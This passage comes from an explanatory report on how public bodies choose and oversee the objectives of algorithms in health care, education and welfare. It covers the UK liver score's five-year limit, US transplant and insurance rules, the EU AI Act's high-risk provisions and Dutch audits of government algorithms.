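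The board also chose where the five points came from, taking them from every other goal in proportion. Sinha suggested that, if the increase had to stay, all of it should come from the points for children, which would protect patients who are hard to match. The directors of the lung programme at Tampa General Hospital worried more about older patients with scarred lungs, who already lose points because the formula gives them a shorter predicted survival after a transplant. Each comment proposes or implies a different objective, and people could make these comments because the weights were public.

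The emergency rule expires after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently. In its August 2026 update, HRSA announced no decision and said the board would meet in late September.

### Kidney reform on hold

The network planned to give kidneys the same kind of score. From January to March 2022, it ran a pairwise exercise with 431 participants, more than twice as many as for lungs. By January 2025, the kidney committee had moved on to fine-tuning the weights and making placement more efficient (Temple, 2025, *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*).

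OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) summarizes a meeting at which one attendee said the plan closely resembled LYFT, or "life years from transplant", a model the transplant community had rejected years before. Others called continuous distribution promising and fairer.

HRSA then told the network to pause the development of such scores until it had dealt with out-of-sequence offers, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026). A working group has since drafted a faster procedure for kidneys that are hard to place. When the board changed the lung weights, one of its concerns was restarting the wider reform. But HRSA had announced no new kidney score by August 2026, more than four years after 431 people compared the goals, and their answers had not changed who gets a kidney.

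### Britain's liver score

Until 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients mainly by need. The organisation then began matching most livers from donors who had died of brain injury to named patients across the country. Its launch presentation, *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, credits the design to statisticians and to working groups of its Liver Advisory Group.

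The British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, explains in plain language that a scheme could put the sickest patients first, or those who would live longest after a transplant, or those who would gain most from it. The designers chose the last of these. In *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant said it expected more years of life from the same number of livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. Patients on the list received a letter about the new scheme.

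The Transplant Benefit Score uses two predictions for each patient:

benefit = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both predictions stop at five years, which has a large effect on patients who could live for decades. Suppose Lena, who is 30, would live 3 years without a transplant and 35 years with one. Suppose Karl, who is 62, would live 1 year without a transplant and 15 years with one.

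| | Lena | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Years gained over a lifetime | 32 | 14 |
| Years gained within five years | 2 | 4 |

Lena would gain more than twice as many years as Karl over a lifetime. But the score counts at most five years after the transplant, so Karl ranks first.

Something similar happens with real patients. Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, modelled scores from the records of a transplant unit. Patients under 50 and patients over 60 were about equally ill by the usual measures, but their scores were far apart:

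| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Alive without a transplant | about 860 | about 260 |
| Alive with a transplant | about 1,570 | about 1,600 |
| Benefit score | about 710 | about 1,320 |

The maximum is 1,826 days, and both groups come close to it after a transplant. Nearly all of the difference between their scores therefore comes from predicted survival without a transplant. The score is meant to balance need against benefit, but it ranks patients mostly by the model's estimate of need. Attia and colleagues also doubt that estimate, because follow-up was limited and waiting-list records can mislead.

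American lung rules also count survival only up to five years, but they draw the opposite complaint, that older patients lose out. This is probably because lung recipients die sooner. The Tampa directors put median survival at about 4.9 years for patients with one common lung disease, so a five-year limit still separates patients who will do well from those who won't, whereas most liver patients in both age groups are still alive at five years.

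### The transplant service's defence and changes

Attia and colleagues' study came out in May 2024, six years after the scheme began. The scheme's own statisticians and clinicians have defended its record. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues report that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years, while survival after transplant got no worse, and conclude that the scheme met its objectives. Attia and colleagues themselves note that the scheme evened out death rates across age groups, which benefits older patients who would have died waiting under the old rules.

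A longer limit would also have drawbacks. It would push older patients down the list, perhaps a long way, and would require predicting outcomes in the 2040s using data from people who had their transplants decades ago. Five years may be a defensible compromise, but choosing it means deciding how much a young patient's later life should count, which is a moral question as well as a statistical one.

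The service had agreed before the launch to update its predictions. In a 2021 paper, NHS Blood and Transplant reported "unexpected results" from this work, which led its advisers to change the years of patient records used as the model's baseline. New estimates took effect on 4 October 2022. The aim, benefit over five years, did not change.

### Why openness was not enough

The British scheme's designers published its aims and methods, and an advisory group discussed them. But the public explanation was about the choice between need, survival and benefit, and "benefit" sounds as if it includes every year a patient gains. The five-year limit was part of the statistical method, so, as with England's exam grades, people could agree with the aim without seeing the detail that determined who would lose.

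The measures of success also hid the effect. Fewer deaths on the waiting list is good news, but the count doesn't distinguish a patient who had 10 more years to gain from one who had 40. Individual patients couldn't detect the pattern either, because a 30-year-old who waits a long time for a liver can't tell whether the cause is age, blood type or a shortage of donors.

The blood-type fault in the American score took about six months to correct, probably because blood type was already a separate item and people were tracking transplant rates for each type. In the British formula, age was not a separate item but affected the result through the survival predictions, so someone had to think of comparing age groups to find the problem.

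A transplant service could make that comparison before launch by publishing scores for invented patients. HRSA's guide already includes three, aged 10, 16 and 69, but they differ in so many ways that the effect of age is hard to see. A better set would change one thing at a time. If the British service had published the scores of a 30-year-old and a 62-year-old with the same blood tests, patients and doctors could have asked about the five-year limit in 2018.

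## What do laws and regulators require?

American law lets a network of volunteers choose the weights used to allocate donated lungs, but makes the network responsible for choosing them in public. Few laws assign a similar responsibility for the AI that hospitals and schools use. A law can set a system's objective, forbid certain objectives, or require a procedure and leave the objective to someone else. Most recent AI laws take the third approach.

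| What the mandate does | Example from health | Example from education |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the objective | Germany's 2022 triage law told doctors to go by short-term chance of survival | England's education secretary directed Ofqual in 2020 to keep grades close to earlier years |
| Forbids an objective | California bars Medi-Cal risk algorithms from relying only on cost and past use of care | The EU bans AI that recognises emotions in schools |
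| Requires a procedure | US hospitals must look for tools that use race, sex or age and reduce the risk of discrimination | EU school authorities will have to assess the effect on rights before they use AI for admissions |

When a law sets the objective, it is clear who chose it. The choice can still be a bad one, as with the direction to Ofqual, or beyond the legislature's powers, as with the German triage law.

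Bans apply only to specific practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine that the EU's AI law prohibits, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and education institutions. The school ban has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A school can't use a camera to judge from pupils' faces whether they are enjoying a lesson, but it can still ask them and try to make lessons more enjoyable.

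### What the EU counts as high-risk

The AI Act's most detailed rules apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify because it is part of a product that needs an outside safety check, as many medical devices do, or because its use is on a list in the Act. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the list as amended in 2026. In education, the list covers admission and assignment to schools, evaluation of what pupils have learned, decisions about the level of education a person can get, and monitoring for cheating during tests. In health and welfare, it covers eligibility for essential public benefits and services, pricing of health and life insurance, and emergency calls and triage.

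In May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), with examples of systems that count as high-risk and systems that do not. The examples below come from two of the Commission's web pages, *Education and vocational training* and *Essential Services*.

| Area | High-risk | Not on the high-risk list |
|---|---|---|
| School places | Assigning pupils by address, siblings and free places | Suggesting courses to a pupil who is deciding where to apply |
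| Marking | Marking work that counts towards a final grade | A language app that pupils choose to use and that leads to no qualification |
| Cheating | Watching pupils during an exam | Checking homework for plagiarism |
| Benefits | Flagging applications for a fraud check | Working out which official should handle an application |
| Care | Deciding who gets scarce home-care hours first | Finding people who need preventive care, if this doesn't affect who gets it |
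| Health insurance | Setting premiums | Deciding whether a claim is valid |

Several systems described earlier would count as high-risk under this draft, including Amsterdam's fraud model. The American cost model's status would depend on how a hospital used its scores. If the hospital only used them to learn how many of its patients need preventive care, the system would probably be outside the list. If it made everyone above the 97th percentile a candidate for extra help, it would be setting priorities for a service, and the exclusion would no longer apply.

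The draft leaves out some important uses. The list includes software that detects cheating in exams but not software that detects copied essays, though being accused of copying may harm a pupil as much as being accused of cheating in an exam. A maths tutor that never affects grades probably wouldn't be covered either, so the Act's high-risk rules wouldn't govern whether it gives hints or answers. The education examples don't include dropout-warning scores.

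A use on the list can also be exempt if it does not materially influence a decision, for example because the software only sorts documents. Systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate people using their personal data, do not qualify for this exemption. For other systems, the provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must register the system and record its reasons, which the authorities can ask to see.

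These examples could still change. The Act required guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission didn't publish a draft until May. Consultation ended on 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). The final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges.

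The Act also covers only systems that "infer" how to produce their output. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people have written. Robodebt's averaging would therefore probably fall outside the Act, although it produced more false debts than any machine-learning system described here. England's exam formula might also fall outside it.

### The provider defines the purpose

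Many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems refer to the system's "intended purpose". The Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as the use that the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. That is usually a vendor, but a ministry that builds its own system is a provider too.

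The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve this purpose. A vendor could therefore meet the definition by declaring that its model forecasts spending and showing that it does so well, even though hospitals use the forecast as a measure of need.

But sales material also counts toward a system's intended purpose. If the vendor of a high-risk system in the EU promised that it would find the people who will benefit most, as Optum does for Impact Pro, benefit would arguably become part of the intended purpose, and a regulator could ask for evidence that the model finds them. This gives vendors a reason to promise less, but hospitals would then at least know what they are buying.

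The provider of a high-risk system must also record what the system "is designed to optimise for", along with its main design choices and assumptions. This record is close to a written statement of the objective, which most of the American agencies in Brauneis and Goodman's study could not produce. But the record is for regulators, and the Act does not require the provider to publish it or to show that the objective was a good choice.

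General-purpose models complicate this division of duties. A school that turns an ordinary chatbot into an exam marker becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. Under a 2026 amendment, the chatbot's original vendor must then supply documents, describe known faults and give access for testing. The vendor can avoid these obligations by stating clearly beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Vendors therefore have an incentive to do so, and a school that ignored the restriction would have to comply without their help.

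### What a hospital or school must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers. They must:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- give the job of overseeing the system to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- make sure that any data they control is relevant to the intended purpose and representative enough;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the provider and regulator if they have reason to think it presents a risk;
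- keep its automatic records for at least six months;
- tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, if it makes or assists decisions about them.

Public authorities must also register their use of a system, and can't use one that is missing from the EU's database.

These duties make the deployer responsible for using the system properly, but proper use is mostly defined by the purpose the provider wrote. A school could follow all the instructions for a dropout score without ever asking whether on-time graduation was the right thing to predict.

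The fundamental-rights impact assessment offers more of an opening. Public bodies must carry one out before they first use a system on the high-risk list, with an exception for critical infrastructure. So must private organisations that provide public services, which can include those in education and health care, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 96*. As the European Commission's *Article 27* explains, the assessment has six parts:

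1. how the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose
2. how long and how often it will use it
3. which groups of people the system is likely to affect
4. what specific harm it could do them
5. how people will oversee it
6. what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

A public hospital required to assess the cost model could truthfully report that the software picks patients for a care programme every month, that it affects people with chronic illnesses, that doctors review the list and that patients can write to the complaints office, even if the model favoured White patients. The fault might come to light in the fourth part of the assessment if somebody compared how ill patients with the same score were. But the hospital would rely partly on information from the provider for that part, and none of the six parts requires it to explain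 why the system predicts cost or to consider what else it might predict.

The duty has other limits. It does not apply to a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a hospital would not have to assess AI that reads chest scans. A deployer can rely on an earlier assessment of a similar use, even one by the provider. The preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups, but the article doesn't require it. The deployer sends the results to the regulator and, if it is a public authority, must also put a summary in the EU's database. That is more than the Dutch government would reveal about SyRI, though a summary may not be enough for an outsider to test a system.

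### The 2026 delay

The high-risk rules have not yet taken effect. Those for the listed uses should have applied from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI:

| System | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as admissions, exam marking and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

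The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text, records that Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents national governments, on 29 June. Their presidents signed it on 8 July, and it came into force on 27 July. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May 2026, but the official text is the better authority.

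The rules apply later, if at all, to systems already in use. If a school authority starts using a vendor's admissions software in November 2027, it and the vendor have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly first. If a system is not meant for public authorities and was in use before the new date, its provider and users may never have to comply, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, even if a better target variable becomes available.

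### Who writes the standards

One official reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Act requires appropriate accuracy, for example, but somebody has to work out what that means in practice. A provider that follows an approved "harmonised" standard can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the law.

In May 2023, the Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August. By October 2026, they had published one, EN 18286, which covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and checks its own work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard to support the Act. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory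 purposes*.

A joint technical committee of the two organisations drafted the standard and sent it to their members, the national standards bodies, for comment. Many of the experts on such committees work for companies, which can afford to send them. Other groups take part too. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, contributed from the beginning.

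EN 18286 applies to every sector and doesn't determine what a hospital's model should predict. Later standards could come closer to setting objectives. For example, a standard on bias might require equal rates of wrong flags across groups. Where illness is more common in one group, as in the imaginary districts of North and South, that requirement would also decide what a clinic had to give up to meet it. A committee of engineers would then have made a choice that a health service might have wanted a citizens' jury to make.

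There is still a good case for standards, because parliaments can't write test procedures, and without a shared method each vendor would choose the one that suited its product. But outsiders find it hard to follow how the standards are developed. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in the development of AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

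### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including systems that apply fixed rules, so it would cover a Canadian scheme like Australia's Robodebt.

Before a department uses such a system, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The answers produce a score, which puts the system at one of four levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. Good safeguards can lower the score by 15 per cent, enough to move some systems down a level. The questionnaire also asks why the department wants to automate and whether it considered other ways to do the job. Those questions address the system's objective more directly than anything in the EU's six parts, although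 the department answers them itself.

The government revised the directive in June 2025 and gave departments until June 2026 to make older systems comply. The directive has little effect on hospitals and schools because the provinces run most of them.

The United Kingdom relies partly on a general law, the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies, including state schools and NHS hospitals, to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. They must seriously consider these aims but do not have to achieve them.

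Courts can still enforce the duty. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached it by using facial recognition without checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court did not accept that as an excuse. A hospital that buys a risk score from a vendor that withholds its training data could face the same argument.

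The UK government also has an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which public bodies explain what a tool is for, how it works and what alternatives they considered. Central departments and many national agencies must publish these records for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. The requirement is government policy rather than statute, and local councils, schools and hospital trusts can choose whether to take part. As a result, parents are more likely to find a record for a ministry's chatbot than for the software that marks their child's work.

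### American rules on care and coverage

In the United States, a 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act bars health organisations that receive federal money from discriminating through the algorithms and other tools they use to support decisions about patients. Since 1 May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of these tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

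Searching the cost model's inputs for race would not have exposed its main fault, because the developer had left race out. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, and a tool that uses age or sex falls under the duty even if it leaves out race. But a hospital that looked only for race among the inputs could conclude that it had nothing to fix. A rule about the target variable, such as California's for Medi-Cal, is better suited to the cost model's fault.

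Other American rules cover insurers that use algorithms to decide whether to pay for care. Since 2024, private insurers in Medicare have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. Suppose software predicts from other patients' records that someone with a broken hip needs 17 days in a nursing home. The insurer can use the prediction as a guide, but can't stop paying on day 17 based on the prediction alone. A health professional with relevant expertise must review a refusal. Under a similar California law, in force since January 2025, only doctors and other licensed professionals can deny care as medically unnecessary.

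These rules limit how insurers use averages, the source of Robodebt's error with annual pay, but they do not remove insurers' financial interest in refusing claims. In January 2026, Medicare itself began a trial in six states in which technology companies help review requests for certain treatments, using AI among other tools, and earn a share of the money Medicare saves. Clinicians must make any decision to refuse, but the payment formula rewards refusals, so it may shape the system's objective more than any rule about who makes the decision. Medicare can adjust the companies' pay based on the quality of their work, which should weaken the incentive to refuse but not remove it.

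### When school authorities refuse

A public body can also decide not to use a system, or not to let others use it. In September 2026, the two largest American school districts announced limits on pupils' use of generative AI. New York City announced a ban for elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students ("AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?", Education Week, September 2026).

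A district can make these decisions without a definition of high risk or a technical standard, and can reverse them if better evidence appears. Schools often can't see the instructions a vendor has given its chatbot. These decisions avoid that problem, which careful buying may not solve.

But limiting who may use a technology is crude, because it treats products with different aims alike. A blanket ban would exclude the tutor from the Turkish experiment as well as the plain chatbot that lowered test scores. Such limits are also hard to enforce, since pupils can use chatbots at home and vendors keep adding AI to software that schools already own. And limits on pupils' use don't address the systems adults use to make decisions about pupils, such as dropout scores.

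### Too heavy or too light?

Critics of the EU's approach disagree about what is wrong with it. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks it demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. The European Parliament and Council accept that the burden has been "heavier than expected", but they blame late standards and slow preparation by national governments. The amendment lets smaller companies submit simpler documents and deployers reuse parts of their data-protection assessments.

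Regulatory burden can also harm people by delaying useful tools. If paperwork keeps a good triage tool out of a hospital for a year, some patients will wait longer than necessary. Small vendors may also give up on public services, which would leave schools and hospitals with even fewer suppliers. Only two suppliers won all ten English contracts for chest-scan AI.

Some civil society groups called the amendment a retreat from hard-won rights, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the AI research project ALFIE. The delay means some pupils and claimants will wait at least 16 more months before anyone has a duty to assess the systems used to judge them.

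Both complaints can be right, because a law can require a lot of work without addressing the main choice, which is what the model should predict. Under the AI Act, a provider may have to write long documents on data, accuracy and oversight for a model that predicts the wrong thing. Cutting those documents would save money but would not improve that choice, and adding to them might not either.

A law that set the target for every service would be worse, because legislators would have to choose for thousands of systems they know little about, and a mistake would be hard to reverse. California's approach to Medi-Cal is more promising where there is strong evidence against a proxy, since it limits the use of that proxy and lets health officials choose among the alternatives.

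For other systems, the EU could build on the record that providers already have to keep of what a high-risk system is designed to optimise for. A public hospital or school could publish that statement with a short explanation of why the objective suits the service. For the cost model, the statement would have been "total medical spending in the coming year", and a nurse or patient could have asked how that related to illness.

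## Which kinds of oversight have caught a wrong objective?

Even if hospitals and schools published what their systems are designed to optimise, somebody would still have to notice when an objective was wrong. For twelve of the systems described so far, the table shows who first pointed out a serious fault, when, and with what information.

| System | Who first showed the fault | How long it had run | What they needed to see | What happened |
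|---|---|---|---|---|
| American cost model | Outside researchers | At least 3 years | Scores, inputs and later medical records | Target changed to a mix of cost and health |
| England's exam grades | A former education official | Not yet in use | The consultation and past results | Dropped |
| San Francisco school places | The school board | 7 years | Enrolment figures | Board voted to replace it; still in use |
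| Boston start times | Parents | Not yet in use | The published schedule | Dropped |
| Wisconsin dropout scores | Researchers and journalists | 11 years | Scores and graduation records | Dropped |
| Robodebt | A government department | Not yet in use | The proposal | Dropped after 4 years |
| Dutch childcare-benefit model | Parents, lawyers, journalists and politicians | Several years | Individual families' cases | Dropped |
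| SyRI | Civil society groups | Up to 6 years | The law; the model stayed secret | Dropped |
| Rotterdam's fraud model | Auditors and city staff | Up to 4 years | The model's inputs | Dropped |
| Amsterdam's fraud model | The Participation Council | Not yet in use | Officials' presentations | Dropped after a pilot |
| British liver score | Doctors and researchers | 6 years | One transplant unit's records | Estimates updated, aim unchanged |
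| American lung score | The transplant network | Under 6 months | Transplant rates by blood type | Weights changed |

How long a system ran is only a rough guide to how many people it affected. SyRI, for example, dates from 2014, but only four local authorities had used it by the time of the ruling, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020).

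Public bodies dropped eight of the twelve systems. Only the cost model and the lung score have had their objectives changed so far. Dropping a system is quicker than agreeing on a better objective, but it can bring back an older process that nobody has tested. After the exam grades, the Office for Statistics Regulation also worried that public bodies would avoid statistical models for fear of a backlash.

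Pointing out a fault was often not enough to stop a system. Officials went ahead with the exam grades, Robodebt and Amsterdam's fraud model despite having heard serious objections.

### Faults of execution and faults of aim

A system can cause harm because bugs, poor data or mistaken arithmetic keep it from meeting its objective, or because the objective itself is wrong. One way to tell which is to ask whether the harm would remain if the system worked perfectly. A perfect forecast of medical spending would still give a low score to a sick patient who seldom gets care, so the cost model had the wrong objective. The liver score did too, if its five-year limit was a mistake, because better estimates would not make it count a young patient's survival beyond five years.

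Many systems have both a wrong objective and faulty execution. Rotterdam trained its model on unrepresentative records, which is a fault of execution, but even a perfectly executed version would have searched only for people who had broken a rule.

Checking a system usually means comparing it with its specification, which can reveal where the system fails to do what was specified. To find a wrong objective, someone has to compare the specification itself with the purpose of the service.

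### Can staff catch it case by case?

Many laws rely on a person to review each decision. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that call for this. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen emphasise that staff can use their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

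Green argues that most research gives little reason to expect any of these to work. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody approve whatever the computer recommends. Staff with real discretion often use it badly. London police who checked facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as the matches really were. American judges often override risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores supported release, and they have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations don't reliably help, and can make people trust wrong recommendations.

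A later experiment tested whether reviewers would resist a system they knew could discriminate. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants for a job or a loan in 12 pairs. One group had no AI. A second had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a model that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this advice might lead them to discriminate, but the group followed it as readily as the second group followed its own model's advice.

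Money may partly explain this, because participants earned more if the applicants they chose did well at a task, and the discriminatory model was more accurate (about 91 to 92 per cent, against 85 per cent for the fair one). But employees in real organisations have targets too, and in follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A reviewer is unlikely to question a model's objective when their employer rewards the outcome it predicts.

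Other results are more favourable. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in American child protection, found smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and income in the choice of families to investigate when staff had an algorithm's advice than when they did not. Staff with the advice also did better than the algorithm was estimated to do alone. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations, apparently using information it lacked. Human review can therefore improve decisions in some settings, but none of these studies tested whether reviewers could tell that a system was predicting the wrong thing.

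*Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which of a system's outputs reach the reviewers. Suppose software ranks 1,000 patients by expected cost and sends the top 30 to a doctor, who approves them all because they are seriously ill. Another 100 patients are just as ill but seldom see a doctor, so their expected costs are low and the software doesn't send their names. The doctor can make 30 good decisions without learning that the other 100 exist. If the hospital added 30 names at random from the rest of the list, about three of those 100 patients would probably be among them.

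Reviewers may also adopt the system's objective. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and others gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score. The EU's AI Act may not do much to prevent this. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), overseers seem to be responsible for checking a system's accuracy against the provider's expectations. They must also protect fundamental rights, but it is unclear whether they have to accept the provider's idea of fairness in doing so.

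Green proposes instead to examine the system before anyone uses it. An agency would have to justify its choice of algorithm in writing, with evidence that staff can oversee it, and could not use it until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This would shift scrutiny from the caseworker to the people who chose the system's aim. Green objects that current policies let managers and vendors blame front-line staff for faults in a design those staff did not choose.

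### What the Dutch auditors looked for

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks whether the Dutch government carries out its policies properly, has examined algorithms more systematically than most auditors. Its first audit of them, *Understanding algorithms* (2021), criticized the aims of government algorithms in general terms, finding that they centered on the government's interests rather than those of citizens.

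The court also wrote a list of questions for testing individual systems, and in 2022 it applied them to nine that were in use. Three met all the basic requirements, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Another three failed mainly on computer security. The housing-benefit office, for example, could not show that only the right staff had access to its algorithm. The remaining three had several problems. The office responsible for identity data had bought software to judge the quality of passport photos, and could not check whether it worked correctly. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias.

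In *Algoritmes getoetst*, the full Dutch report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), auditors ask whether the organisation has set an aim for the algorithm, whether it has translated that aim into usable features of the model and data, and whether the people who use the system or are affected by it helped develop it. The court found that in many cases the organisations had set a clear aim.

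An auditor who asked only whether the cost model had a clear aim would have had to answer yes. The question about translating the aim is more promising, because it could lead an auditor to ask how spending represents a patient's need for care. But the list has no question about whether the aim itself is good, because auditors are not elected and would be making policy if they rejected a minister's lawful goal. They can still report that a target variable does not match the minister's announced goal.

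The court left out pilots and systems no longer in use. It had chosen the childcare-benefit risk model, but the tax authority had stopped using it in July 2020, after seven years, so the auditors examined other systems.

The audit did not stop any of the six systems immediately. The minister responsible for digitalisation asked the departments' own technology and privacy officers whether it was safe to keep using them, and accepted their assurances. The Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The police began to phase out the crime-forecasting system in December 2025, more than ten years after they introduced it, and gave one of their own evaluations as the reason (Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*). The audit may also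 have contributed.

Police withdrew another tool, which predicted who would become violent, more abruptly. In 2023 they told the investigative journalism platform Follow the Money that they doubted the tool's usefulness and had immediately stopped using it (NL Times, 2023). That doubt comes closer to questioning the tool's aim than anything in the 2022 audit of the police.

Inspectors have also caught serious faults in how systems carry out their objectives. In February 2026, the Dutch justice inspectorate criticised OxRec, a risk score that probation officers use about 44,000 times a year in advising judges and prosecutors. The score often underestimated the risk of reoffending, according to NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). A corrected version would predict reoffending more accurately, but the inspectors would need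 different evidence to show that it led to better advice.

For the Netherlands Court of Audit's next survey, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. For 35 per cent of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system was meeting expectations. In some cases this was because nobody had set goals beforehand, which left an auditor with nothing to compare the results with.

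### Do impact assessments and registers change anything?

Seven of the nine systems in the 2022 audit had a data-protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires when the risks to privacy are high. Four of those seven still failed the audit. The two systems without an assessment, at the police and the identity-data office, were among the three with the widest range of problems. The assessments may have helped, or better-run organisations may be more likely to do them.

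An impact assessment played a part in ending the childcare-benefit risk model. The tax authority stopped using the model because it did not comply with privacy law, and the assessment had not adequately described the privacy risks or how to reduce them. But the legal problem was privacy rather than the model's objective, and parents and journalists had already been exposing the scandal for years.

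Amsterdam reviewed Smart Check much more extensively. The Algorithm Register lists separate assessments of its effects on data protection and human rights, another on AI in general, and a security check. The city also used the Court of Audit's list of questions. These reviews may have improved the model, but the city went ahead with it after completing them, and the pilot then revealed bias that they had missed.

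It is hard to find a documented case in which an impact assessment led a public body to change what a model predicts. Some cases may be unrecorded, since an official who fills in the form, realises that the target is wrong and picks another may leave no public trace. But the timing of assessments is often poor, because an agency usually assesses a system once it has a design to describe, and by then it has spent money on it and may have promised results to a minister.

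Outsiders can at least learn from a register that a system exists. Only 5 per cent of the 433 systems in the 2024 survey were in the Dutch register. Many of the rest were experiments or internal tools such as speech-to-text software, so the figure doesn't show how many important systems were missing. But the court also found that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, because doing so can spare them further requirements.

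Amsterdam's own register entry for Smart Check would mislead another city looking for a model to copy. It marks the system as out of use but still lists the expected advantages as if the city had achieved them. According to the entry, the model treats groups more equally than before, judges applications better than staff and leads to fewer unnecessary investigations. In the pilot, the model treated groups less equally, was not clearly better than staff at judging applications and led to more unnecessary investigations. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, nearly two years after it announced the end of the project.

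A register entry could be more useful if the agency had to state the target variable, the expected result and the actual result, and update the actual result after every evaluation.

### What live pilots add

Tests on old records cover only cases that staff chose in the past, whereas a pilot covers all incoming cases and also shows how staff respond to the model. In Amsterdam, the two groups differed greatly. According to Lighthouse Reports, more than half of the cases in the training data were labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the wider group. A threshold that suits the first group will flag far too many people in the second. Lighthouse Reports thinks this explains why the model led to more investigations, and that the city could have fixed the problem by raising the threshold. It found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

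The city had written down its goals before the pilot, which made it easy to recognise failure. But the register entry says only that the city would decide afterwards whether the new method was better, and gives no result that would require it to stop. A firmer rule might end the pilot if the model flags more people than caseworkers do, or if it wrongly flags one group 1.25 times as often as another. Officials who have spent years on a project would then find it harder to explain away bad results.

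In a small pilot, a few cases can push the ratio over the threshold by chance. If a pilot wrongly flags 10 of 100 women and 8 of 100 men, the ratio is exactly 1.25, but with one fewer woman flagged it would be about 1.13. The rule should therefore specify a minimum number of cases as well as a ratio.

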